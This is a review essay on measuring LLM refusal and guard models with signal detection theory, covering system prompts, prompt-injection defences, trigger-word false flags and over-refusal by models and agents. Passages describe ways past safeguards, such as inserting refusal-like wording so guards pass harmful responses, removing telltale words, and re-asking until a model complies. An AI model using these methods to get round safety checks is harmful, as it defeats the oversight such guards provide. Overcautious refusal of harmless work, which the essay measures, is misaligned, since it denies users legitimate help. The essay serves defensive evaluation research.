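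Both rates also depend heavily on the prompts. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 all scored at least 93% on an established safety leaderboard and below 70% on the new harmful prompts. This was partly because the leaderboard averaged tests of refusal with tests of whether the output contained offensive language, and models that refuse a lot did badly on the second kind. For false refusals, *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) selected harmless prompts close to the point where models switch to refusing, and found much higher refusal rates on them than on the pool behind OR-Bench. A value of d′ therefore describes a model on a particular set of requests, and comparing values from different sets can mislead.

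### Changing the system prompt and keeping the requests

Comparisons between models change everything at once: data, size, training method and developer. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, kept the model and the requests fixed and changed only the system prompt. They wrote prompts for eight different priorities:

- answering directly
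- refusing
- asking for clarification
- relying on evidence
- following the instruction with the highest authority
- ignoring instructions inside quoted text
- offering safe partial help
- treating harmful text as material to analyse

Each priority had prompts at three levels of clarity. A vague prompt named the priority, an explicit one also stated when it applied, and the most detailed one added what to do in uncertain cases. Each priority had three wordings at each level, which made 72 system prompts in total.

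Gupta and Tanwisuth gave ten open-weight models 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests from XSTest and HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Because of the cost, they gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 requests each, all from XSTest. They then calculated d′ and c for each combination of model, priority and clarity. The table gives each factor's partial η², the share it explains of the variation that the other factors leave unexplained.

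| Factor | Partial η² for d′ | Partial η² for c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | .914 | .942 |
| Priority in the system prompt | .080 | .286 |
| Clarity of the system prompt | .014 (not significant) | .188 |

Prompts that put refusing first gave the lowest average criterion, 0.302, and prompts that put answering first gave the highest, 0.553. All 13 models shifted in this direction. For a model with a d′ of 2.37, about the average in the experiment, these criteria correspond to refusing 81% of harmful and 7% of harmless requests when refusing comes first, and 74% and 4% when answering does. Prompts that specified more precisely when to refuse also made models readier to refuse, lowering the average criterion from 0.506 to 0.363, but barely changed how well they told harmful from harmless requests, with average d′ staying between 2.35 and 2.41.

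The priority had some effect on d′, which averaged 2.46 with prompts that favoured answering and 2.25 with prompts that favoured evidence. Most other differences were not significant, and their direction varied by model. Prompts that favoured answering also had the highest criterion, so unequal curve widths could explain part of their advantage. Differences between models were far larger. Among the ten models tested on all 850 requests, d′ ranged from 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to 3.02 for Gemma 4 31B. Three successive generations of Qwen models scored 1.82, 2.35 and 2.94, although they also differed in size.

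The results for the three proprietary models are much less reliable. Only eight of the 28 requests shared by all 13 models were harmful, so one changed decision moves a model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 12.5 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's d′ of 4.08 was the highest in the experiment, but it is too uncertain to rank the model above GPT-6 Astra (3.14) or Claude Opus 5.5 (2.88). The main conclusion doesn't depend on these models. Among the ten open-weight models alone, the priority still explained far more of the variation in c (.360) than in d′ (.063), and the same was true for all 13 models on the 28 shared requests (.215 against .060).

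How Gupta and Tanwisuth labelled the responses matters more. For d′ and c, they counted everything except an outright refusal as a failure to refuse. They therefore scored a model as missing the harm even when it answered a harmful request with a clarifying question or a safe alternative. Clarifying questions made up about a third of all responses across the full experiment, and prompts that favoured them raised their share from 32% to 47%. The measured d′ therefore reflects how models use refusal and may understate how well they recognise harm.

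The labels came from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which saw only the response, and a panel of judges settled disagreements. One person checked 105 responses from the proprietary models and agreed with 69% of the final labels. The labels matched for 18 of 21 refusals but only 5 of 27 cases of safe help. Gupta and Tanwisuth describe no attacks on the models, so their results apply to plain requests. They do not establish whether a stricter system prompt makes a jailbreak harder, or whether models with a high d′ resist one better.

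### Successive versions of the same models

The clearest published series of d′ and c across model versions comes from a related problem. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested when agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) hold back from acting. Each of their 263 pairs contains a task that the agent should complete and a nearly identical one that it should not, for example because a detail is missing, two instructions conflict or a necessary tool is broken. Most of these tasks involve no malicious user, so the results bear on refusal only by analogy. Here H is the share of should-stop tasks on which the agent held back, and FA is the share of should-act tasks on which it held back. As before, a lower c means that the agent holds back more readily.

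| Series | Model | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 1.39 | 0.04 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 1.21 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 0.12 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 1.37 | 0.13 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 1.78 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | 1.27 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.46 | 0.29 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.63 | 0.29 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73 | 0.01 |
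| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.49 | 0.85 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.06 | 0.56 |

Each d′ is uncertain by roughly ±0.25, so the small changes from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 mean little. The Anthropic and Google series also mix newer models with larger ones. Between DeepSeek's two models, the threshold rose while discrimination hardly changed. Liu and colleagues say that training that rewards action would produce this pattern.

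GPT-5.5 discriminates better than GPT-5 but also has a higher threshold for holding back. It completed more of the tasks it should have completed (87.3% against 74.3%) and held back less often when it should have stopped (61.2% against 70.1%). The second change reflects the higher threshold rather than a poorer ability to tell when to stop. Better discrimination (a higher d′) makes it possible to reduce both kinds of error, but a developer can use the whole improvement to reduce only one.

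Liu and colleagues also tested two versions of instructions about restraint in the system prompts of three models. The milder version told the agent that it could ask or decline if something was unclear. The stronger version listed what to check before acting, and the researchers wrote it knowing what kinds of problem the test contained. Both versions lowered c in all three models. The stronger version also raised d′ from 1.49 to 1.90 in Gemini 3 Flash and from 1.32 to 1.80 in DeepSeek V4 Pro. In Claude Opus 4.7, it raised d′ only from 1.73 to 1.77, and the share of should-act tasks on which the model held back rose from 18.8% to 40.7%.

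This qualifies the finding of Gupta and Tanwisuth. A system prompt can apparently improve discrimination if it tells the model to check for specific evidence that it wasn't already checking for. Most deployers can't write such a prompt, because they don't know in advance what will go wrong.

### Moving the threshold on purpose

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tested whether the two quantities can change separately inside a model's weights. Each question describes a physical situation and asks whether using a certain tool is wise. For instance, a humidifier helps in a very dry room but does harm in a dangerously wet one. A fixed rule scores how much the tool would help, and the score is positive when the right answer is yes. A model's sensitivity, which corresponds to d′, is how steeply its share of yes answers rises with this score. Its criterion is the score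 at which it answers yes half the time. Because yes here means acting, a positive criterion means reluctance to act, the opposite of the convention for refusal.

Dong and colleagues made a steered copy of each of four models by adding a fixed direction to its activations, then trained the unsteered model to imitate the copy's answers. Separately, they trained each model on the correct answers.

| Model | Sensitivity: before / after imitation / after correct answers | Criterion: before / after imitation / after correct answers |
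|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 / 0.55 / 1.09 | 2.33 / −2.11 / −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.75 / 0.73 / 1.22 | 1.88 / 0.86 / 0.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36 / 0.35 / 1.56 | 2.17 / 0.30 / −0.41 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.59 / 0.42 / 1.16 | above 3 / 0.19 / 0.08 |

Imitation moved the criterion a long way without significantly changing any model's sensitivity. For Qwen3.5 and Gemma, the data rule out all but a small change in sensitivity, while for the other two models a moderate change remains possible. A random direction of the same size moved the criterion at most a fifth as far. Training on correct answers changed both the criterion and sensitivity, so in this experiment the researchers could move the criterion alone but did not raise sensitivity alone.

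Imitation also raised accuracy by one to five points, although the models had become no better at judging the situations. All four had started out too reluctant to act, so acting more readily raised their scores. They also acted more readily on six other benchmarks, in every case that Dong and colleagues could score. Accuracy on those benchmarks rose where a model had started out reluctant and mostly stayed level or fell where it had started out too ready to act. A developer who lowers false refusals and sees overall accuracy go up therefore can't conclude that the model understands requests better, because the test may simply contain many requests that a strict model gets wrong.

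Part of the shift was a growing preference for the word "yes". When the researchers reworded their own questions so that "no" meant acting, most of the shift on those questions changed sign. But in the two models they checked, the threshold also moved on benchmarks without yes-or-no answers, and by more than a preference for "yes" could explain. None of these benchmarks measures refusal of harmful requests, so the experiment shows that a language model's threshold can move without its discrimination changing, but not that safety training works this way.

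### Why the error rates don't identify a cause

These results are compatible. A system prompt mostly moves one model's refusal threshold, so false refusals fall as missed harm rises. A different model may make fewer errors of both kinds if it learned from better data or has more capacity. The one-threshold account describes what most prompts do to a single model, but it cannot explain why d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, differs so much between models.

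A higher d′ doesn't favour any one of the remaining accounts. Two models could each refuse 95 of 100 harmful requests and 20 of 100 harmless ones, giving both a d′ of 2.49, but for different reasons. One refuses any request that contains an alarming word, and its 20 false refusals are questions about killing processes and shooting photographs. The other refuses based on the user's apparent intent, and its 20 false refusals are security questions that an intruder might also have asked. Better training data would help the first model, while the second would need more information about its users.

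The false refusal and missed harm rates also don't measure brittleness. Suppose one model always refuses the same 20 of 100 harmless requests, while another refuses each of the 100 with a probability of 20%. Both have an expected false refusal rate of 20%, but only the second sometimes changes its decision when an identical request is repeated.

An adversarial attack can lower a model's refusal rate by making harmful requests harder to tell from harmless ones, or by making all requests look safer. Suppose a jailbreak cuts the first model's refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 40%. If we keep the old false refusal rate of 20%, d′ appears to fall from 2.49 to 0.59. But the jailbreak might also reduce refusals of harmless requests written in the same format. If those fell to about 0.3%, d′ would still be 2.49 and only the threshold would have moved. Distinguishing the two cases requires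 testing harmless requests in the attacker's format alongside the harmful ones.

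## Controlled experiments: changing one surface cue and keeping the intent

Two models with the same d′ can make errors for different reasons, and a controlled change of wording can reveal those reasons. An experimenter adds one surface cue, such as the word "override", to a harmless request and keeps the intent the same. If the model answered before and refuses now, it has made a sensitivity error, and the added cue caused it. The cue can also be a position in the prompt or a requested format, such as a list. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) examines format cues.

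The experiment needs a control, because any added word makes a request longer and perhaps stranger. A good control is a word of similar length and grammatical type that is no more common in attacks than elsewhere. Suppose a guard model flags 5 of 100 harmless requests, 40 when each contains "override", and 6 when each contains "configure" instead. The particular word then accounts for about 34 of the flags. If "configure" had produced 38 flags, the guard would be reacting to inserted words in general. For a trigger word t and a control word r, reliance on the trigger means:

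P(refuse | request + t) ≫ P(refuse | request) ≈ P(refuse | request + r)

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) set out this condition in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, which tests the effects of position, trigger words and topic. They studied defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for the model in text it reads, such as a web page. Detecting an injection is a different task from refusing a harmful request, but a defence can fail in the same two ways, by rejecting harmless text or letting an attack through.

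Two of the defences, StruQ and SecAlign, retrain the model. StruQ uses reserved separators to distinguish instructions from data, and trains the model to prioritise the instructions. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of desirable and undesirable responses. In the training data for such defences, attacks often come late in the prompt and use stock phrases about ignoring earlier instructions. Li and colleagues argue that a model will rely on such a cue if the cue carries much more information about the label than the intent does. When the labels are correct, no cue can carry more information than the intent, because the intent determines the label completely. But the cue only has to be easier to learn than the intent, which is how Liu and colleagues explain false refusals triggered by words like "exploit".

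### Position and topic

Li and colleagues tested the effect of position by putting two unrelated harmless questions from the same benchmark into one prompt and scoring the answers separately. MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and GPQA contains very hard science questions. The table gives the share of questions each model "refused" in the first position and then in the second.

| Model | Defence | MMLU: first / second | GPQA: first / second |
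|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.5% / 4% | 0% / 8% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 6% / 90% | 14% / 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 3.5% / 34% | 4% / 50% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 2.7% / 2.3% | 24% / 16% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 2.4% / 62.2% | 14% / 34% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 1.1% / 89.6% | 6% / 74% |

All four defended models refused the second question far more often than the first, and accuracy fell as refusals rose. Llama 3 with StruQ answered 60% of the MMLU questions correctly when they came first and 5% when they came second.

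Mistral's rises to 62% and 90% are better evidence for position bias than Llama 3's more striking rise from 6% to 90%. Llama 3's prompt put the second question in a separate "input" field, and StruQ trains a model to give such fields less authority than instructions. The system prompt did tell the model to answer both questions, but a model that ignored the second one may have been doing what the defence had trained it to do. Mistral's prompt put both questions in the same field, so its results are harder to explain this way.

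Li and colleagues also defined "refusal" in an unusual way, counting one whenever they could not extract an answer. A model that answered the first question and then stopped would count as having refused the second. They also found that StruQ made Llama 3's outputs much shorter on harmless questions. Some of the effect may therefore come from a tendency to give one short answer, rather than from judging the later text to be dangerous.

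The paper is also inconsistent about the undefended models. The main text describes testing them on both single and paired questions, but according to the appendix, their figures in the table come from single questions. Li and colleagues avoid this problem in a follow-up experiment, in which they put five MMLU questions into each of 173 prompts and gave these to Mistral with and without StruQ. The undefended model's response rate stayed steady, while the defended model's dropped sharply from the second question onwards. Defence training made this model sensitive to a question's position, whether or not it had learned to treat later text as suspicious.

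The topic test is much weaker. Li and colleagues reasoned that a defence trained mostly on text about instructions and security might reject unfamiliar subjects, so they measured accuracy on GPQA, MMLU and competition mathematics problems. Average accuracy fell from 31.6% to 12.8% when they added StruQ to Llama 3, and from 23.3% to 10.1% when they added SecAlign to Mistral. But they did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, and retraining can reduce accuracy for many reasons.

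This test may also partly repeat the position test. The appendix describes the test's prompts as single questions, but five of its six averages match, to within a tenth of a percentage point, those calculated from the position test, where half the questions came second. If the figures come from the same runs, the loss attributed to topic includes the loss caused by position.

### Trigger words

The trigger-word test uses prompts from NotInject, a dataset that Li and Liu (2024) introduced in *InjecGuard*. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of injection attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, then kept those that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed the irrelevant words. Li and Liu then had the language model write harmless sentences around the remaining words, and checked the results by hand. The dataset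 has 339 prompts, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words.

All four open-source injection guards in the test classified fewer than 60% of NotInject's harmless prompts correctly. The second version of ProtectAI's guard, for example, flagged the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" as an attack. LakeraGuard, a commercial product, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 did well on the harmless prompts but were weak at detecting real attacks. NotInject alone can't measure this weakness, because it contains no attacks.

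While building their own guard, Li and Liu also checked for biased words more directly, by feeding a trained guard every item in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't carry out an injection attack, so if the guard flagged a word, it had learned to treat that word alone as a sign of an attack.

Li and colleagues tested five guards on the NotInject prompts that contain three trigger words, then tested them again with those words removed. They also measured how often the guards flagged other harmless prompts.

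| Guard | Other harmless prompts | With trigger words | Same prompts, trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The NotInject paper's headline claim is that inserting a single trigger word increases false refusals by up to 50%. That figure comes from LakeraGuard, whose false refusal rate rises from 9.1% to 58.5%, but the comparison uses two different sets of prompts, and each prompt in the second set contains three trigger words. When the prompts stay the same, the trigger words add only about 11 percentage points to LakeraGuard's false refusal rate. Something else about the NotInject sentences must explain most of the difference.

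The last two columns of the table are therefore the better test. Trigger words caused more than half of ProtectAI's false flags and most of PromptGuard's, but almost none of Deepset's. Removing words may leave a sentence ungrammatical, which could itself cause a guard to flag it and hide part of the effect of removing the trigger words. A fair control would remove an equal number of other words. Li and colleagues say matched control words did not raise refusals in their insertion test, but they give no figures.

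The evidence that defence training creates trigger-word bias in the main models is weaker still. In this test, the models were told that malicious hackers had written some of the prompts, and they classified each prompt as an attack or not instead of answering it. Of the 113 prompts with trigger words, Llama 3 flagged 7.1% with no defence, 12.4% with StruQ and 15.9% with SecAlign. The difference between no defence and StruQ is six prompts. For Mistral, StruQ raised the share from 2.7% to 15%, but SecAlign lowered it to zero.

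A newer group of guards makes few of these errors. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran eight guards on NotInject and counted the false flags by number of trigger words.

| Guard | 1 trigger word | 2 trigger words | 3 trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
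| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Granite Guardian falsely flags more prompts as the number of trigger words increases, from 2 to 6 and then 12 out of 113, as we would expect if each word added to the apparent danger. None of the other guards falsely flags more than four prompts at any level.

These results don't rule out shortcuts in the newer guards. These guards screen for harmful content such as violence and hate speech, so they probably didn't learn to associate "ignore" or "override" with danger. Harmless prompts that sound violent, such as "how to kill a mosquito", may be a fairer test. WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of the prompts in one such set, and LLaDA-Guard wrongly flagged 12%. The set has no matched versions in plain wording, so it can't isolate the effect of a word. Still, the contrast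 with NotInject suggests that a word becomes a trigger when a guard's training data links it to danger, as the shared-shortcuts account predicts.

The two guards with no false flags on NotInject also differ in how well they detect harm. F1, the usual combined score for detection, falls when a guard misses harm or raises false alarms. ShieldGemma's average F1 across six test sets was between 35 and 75 out of 100, depending on model size, while LLaDA-Guard's was 85. On one test set, the smallest ShieldGemma had an F1 of only 26 but scored 91 on a measure of how well it ranked harmful texts above harmless ones. Its threshold for flagging a text was too high to make good use of that ranking, so its low rate of false flags is weak evidence about whether it relies on shortcuts. LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues built themselves, did not have this problem. It compares how well the labels "safe"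 and "unsafe" each explain the whole text, a method they designed to discourage reliance on a few telling words.

A cue can also lie outside the text a guard is meant to judge. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. They asked the guards to classify only the response, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Switching to the unsafe prompt raised the share of responses flagged as unsafe by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It made almost no difference to ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for judging prompts and responses. This experiment isolates its cue better than most trigger-word tests because the text being judged doesn't change.

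### Whether the same cues cause missed harm

A guard can stop reacting to the word "override" without learning to recognise an attack. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found that guards relied heavily on keywords and did much worse when the distribution of keywords changed. To become robust, the guards had to learn the features that do indicate harm as well as rely less on keywords.

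To blame one cue for both kinds of error, an experimenter has to vary it in harmful requests as well as harmless ones. If a system relies on alarming words, the results should look like this:

| | With alarming words | Without alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | More false refusals | Mostly answered |
| Harmful request | Mostly refused | More missed harm |

NotInject contains only harmless requests. Li and Zhao (2026), who also worked on the surface-heuristics study, report both kinds of error for the same defences in *The Autonomy Tax*. They tested the models on 289 attacks and 61 harmless technical texts containing words such as "bypass" or "override".

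| Model | Defence | Attacks refused | Harmless texts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 82.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 37.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 12.8% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 18.0% | 54.5% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 6.6% | 36.1% |

Llama 3 with StruQ refused harmless texts almost twice as often as attacks. It refused 70% of harmless general technical texts and 71% of harmless texts about security, so the subject made little difference. SecAlign refused 3% of the general texts and 45% of the security ones. Li and Zhao conclude that the defences had learned shortcuts, which made them reject harmless texts containing familiar trigger words and miss attacks that lacked those words.

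Li and Zhao's choice of samples makes this conclusion much less secure. They selected 160 of the attacks because an undefended model had refused them and a defended model had carried them out, and the other 129 because they often got past several defences. They also formally define the harmless samples as texts that an undefended model completes and a defended one refuses. Much of the contrast in the table therefore comes from how they selected the samples. They say the set is meant to show what kinds of failure occur, not how often. Even on these samples, Mistral with StruQ refused slightly more attacks than undefended Mistral, so the defence did not always make both errors worse.

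A simple keyword rule doesn't fit the attack results well either. If Llama 3 with StruQ refused any text containing words like "ignore" and "override", it should also refuse most attacks that try to override the model's instructions. It refused 32% of them, less than half its refusal rate on harmless texts. It refused fewer of the attacks that used a misleading pretext (22%) or encoding (14%). SecAlign refused slightly fewer override attacks (25%) than pretext attacks (27%), which the keyword rule doesn't predict.

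Damage to the model's general abilities could also explain some of these failures. On 97 harmless tasks that required software tools, undefended Llama 3 produced a valid first action 97% of the time, compared with 23% for the StruQ version. Most of the StruQ failures were malformed outputs, produced before the model had read any outside text. A model damaged this way might mishandle both harmless texts and attacks without relying on any particular word. SecAlign produced no malformed outputs, but it refused to act on 47% of the tasks.

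Meta SecAlign, Meta's version of SecAlign built on Llama 3.1, failed in a different way. It refused 97% of the attacks that used familiar trigger words to ask it to drop its constraints, but only 47% of direct requests, which lacked those words. If it relied on the words to detect attacks, we would expect it to refuse harmless texts containing them too, but its false refusal rate was 0.2%. This figure must come from a larger sample than the 61 harmless texts, because a single error among them would give 1.6%. The two groups of attacks also differed in more than their wording, so the results suggest, but don't establish, that a system may depend on cues to detect attacks without making many false refusals.

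Other cues lead to missed harm by making a text look safe. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes how guards that screen a model's responses can pass a harmful response when it contains wording that resembles a refusal. The experiment tests nine guards from six families on two test sets, which contain 282 and 394 harmful responses. It inserts three refusal-like phrases into each response, one at a time, and counts how often at least one of them changes the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. Only responses that the guard originally caught can count, so a guard that already misses most harm will appear less affected.

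A shortcut of this kind could come from training data in which nearly every refusal was labelled safe. It resembles the trigger-word problem, but this cue makes the guard more likely to judge a text safe, whereas trigger words make it more likely to judge a text harmful. A guard could therefore flag a harmless text because it contains the word "override" and pass a harmful one because it sounds like a refusal. Both errors would come from shortcuts, but removing one shortcut would not necessarily affect the other.

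Position in a prompt may contribute to both false alarms and missed harm. Lek and colleagues placed the harmful part of a prompt at the beginning, middle or end and surrounded it with increasing amounts of harmless filler. Several guards' F1 scores dropped sharply when the harmful part came early in a long prompt. Because F1 combines both errors, the drop doesn't show how much harm the guards missed. Lek and colleagues attribute the weakness to how left-to-right language models process text, whereas Li and colleagues attribute the rejection of later questions to training data, so the same cue may affect two systems for different reasons.

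Removing telltale words from harmful text is a more direct test. Golchin and Wetter found that models complied with far more requests after this edit, but it changes more than one cue. *The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger effect on probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Removing the words reduced a score for how well the probes separated malicious and benign prompts from a perfect 1.0 to below 0.10. If a probe had only lost its cue, its score should have fallen to about 0.5, the score for guessing. A score below 0.10 means that the probe ranked most malicious prompts as safer than benign ones, so the edit probably did more than remove information. The result also covers only probes, so the model itself might still have refused.

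*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) varied harm and alarming words separately. Refusal depended mainly on harm, although alarming words caused some extra refusals of harmless requests. This is evidence against a large shared effect, but the experiment may have missed a smaller one, because three of the four small models already refused nearly all ordinary harmful prompts, leaving little room for alarming words to raise the rate.

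A ceiling effect can hide how much alarming words influence refusals of harmful requests. Suppose, as in signal detection theory, that the apparent danger of each type of request follows a bell curve, and that alarming words raise it by half a standard deviation. If a type of harmless request averages one standard deviation below the refusal threshold without the words, adding them raises its refusal rate from 16% to 31%. If a type of harmful request averages two and a half standard deviations above the threshold without the words, adding them raises its refusal rate only from 99.4% to 99.9%. An experiment with 100 harmful requests would almost certainly miss that difference.

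Suppose an attacker uses some other method to lower the apparent danger of the harmful requests by two and a half standard deviations. The model would then refuse 69% of those with alarming words and 50% of those without, so a cue that seemed irrelevant to plain requests would make a difference of 19 percentage points under attack. But the cue might also have no effect on harmful requests at all. To find out, experimenters would have to change the same cue in harmless requests and in harmful requests that the model refuses about half the time, with control words for both.

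The experiments identify a cause of false refusals in some systems. Trigger words produced much of ProtectAI's false flagging, and an unsafe prompt made several guards reject a safe response. Other guards barely reacted to the same cues, so a developer has to test each system with the cues its training may have taught it. None of these experiments shows that removing a cue's influence would also make the system harder to attack.

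## Reworded and repeated requests: ordinary instability and deliberate attack

Users reword, reformat and repeat their requests without trying to trigger any particular cue, and a brittle model may change its decision when they do. If brittleness and adversarial vulnerability have the same cause, the models whose decisions change most under ordinary variation should also fail most often under attack. Theory and measurements both support such a link for image classifiers.

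### From random noise to a nearby error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues asked why a tiny, carefully chosen change can fool a classifier that withstands most random noise (*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, 2019). Adding random noise with standard deviation σ to each of the n pixel values in a correctly classified image typically moves the image a distance of about σ√n from the original.

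Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong labels is flat and lies at distance d from the original image. Noise can cause an error only through the part of it that points straight at the boundary, because the rest runs parallel to it. That part has a standard deviation of σ, however many pixel values there are. If noise causes an error with probability μ, the nearest error therefore lies at

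d = −σ × z(μ)

where z is the function used earlier to calculate d′. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, z is −2.33 and d is 0.23. A small colour image with 3,072 values would typically move 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 under this noise. So random changes of size 5.54 fool the classifier only once in a hundred tries, yet a chosen change less than a twentieth of that size always does. An image with only three values would typically move 0.17, which is less than the distance to the error. The attacker's advantage comes from the number of dimensions, because random noise spreads over all of them while an attacker can put the whole change into one direction.

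As the error rate falls, the distance to the nearest error grows only slowly. At one error in a million, that distance would still be just 0.48.

Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several trained classifiers. For most test images, the nearest error they could find was about as far away as the formula predicts. In one case, they added noise with σ = 0.08 to a panda photograph, and the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy versions "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246 from the photograph, and they found one at 0.189. But when they searched for any wrong label, they found one at 0.024, so the errors that noise produces can be a poor guide to how close the nearest error is.

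A theorem about Gaussian noise does not require the boundary to be flat. For any classifier with error rate μ under the noise, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ × z(μ) of an error. The theorem covers only the noisy images, so a classifier could in principle make errors in noise and still have none close to the clean image. Ford and colleagues found such an exception, a digit classifier whose training had made it more robust to small attacks but no better in noise.

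The argument also assumes that the change doesn't affect the correct label, but Tramèr and colleagues' later experiments with digits showed that larger changes can. And the link depends on the kind of variation, which a single score for ordinary robustness would hide. Training against attacks made a classifier better at handling noise, but its accuracy on images with severely altered contrast fell from 85% to 55%.

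### Three reasons why a decision varies

The formula has no direct equivalent for chatbots, because an attacker who types words can't move a request by 0.23 in an arbitrary direction, and a set of paraphrases has no σ. A chatbot can also change its decision on an identical request, because its word choice is partly random. At least three things can make its decisions vary.

- The request may lie near the decision boundary, so that any small change can tip the decision either way.
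- The model may rely on a surface cue that one version of the request contains and another lacks.
- Random sampling may produce a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

Inconsistent decisions support the shared-shortcuts account only if they come from reliance on a cue. Even a model that assessed intent perfectly would, because of random sampling, sometimes comply with and sometimes refuse the same request when the right decision is unclear.

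Studies that collect one response per paraphrase can't separate the effect of wording from random variation in the model's responses. If a model refuses a request half the time whatever the wording, its responses to two paraphrases will disagree in half of all comparisons. Even at a refusal rate of 95%, they will disagree in 9.5% of comparisons. To isolate the effect of wording, an experimenter has to repeat each version several times and compare the refusal rates.

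### Repeating the same request

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much models' responses vary when a request is repeated word for word. He gave 876 plainly worded harmful requests to each of four models 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the sampling is). Another model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. The table counts a flip whenever a request received more than one label.

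| Model | Responses that refused | Requests that flipped, temperature 0 | Requests that flipped, temperature 1 | Requests that flipped, all 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Some of these flips are between a refusal and a partial answer, which makes little difference to safety. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Inconsistent labelling can also produce flips. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests at temperature 0, but the judge labelled 9 of those sets inconsistently. At temperature 0 a model should always choose its most likely next word, though small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

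Nearness to the boundary explains much of the remaining instability. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreed with each other, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm varied that much. Larsen suggests that this reflects models' uncertainty about whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. Requests with words like "hack" or "bomb" were slightly more stable than others (a correlation of 0.18). This could be because models rely on alarming words or because such requests tend to be more clearly harmful.

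Larsen also argues that attackers can exploit the variation by asking again. In 454 combinations of model and request, only 13% of the total, at least one of the 20 responses was a full answer. The median number of tries needed to get one was two, which means that in about half of these combinations the model was already answering at least half the time. Repetition helped most with requests that the model was already inclined to answer. Larsen tested no designed jailbreaks, and all four models are small.

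### Rewording the request

*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) studied the opposite error, false refusals, using about 10,000 harmless prompts in groups of paraphrases. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts. But Mistral scored 41% and Qwen 0.4% on a "confusion rate" meant to capture contradictory decisions about similar prompts.

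This score is weak evidence that the two models differ in consistency despite having the same false refusal rate, though such a difference is possible. The score compares each refused prompt with the five most similar accepted ones, and it rises as the model's internal representations and word predictions for them diverge. A high score means the model processed the prompts differently, which could be because the prompts themselves differed. The test for whether a paraphrase kept the original intent was also fairly loose.

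Both studies tested Qwen 3 8B. It had the lowest confusion rate of the nine models Anonto and colleagues tested on harmless paraphrases, but the highest overall flip rate of the four models Larsen tested on repeated harmful requests. The two measures are too different for a firm conclusion, but the contrast does not support the idea that a single trait of instability affects both kinds of request.

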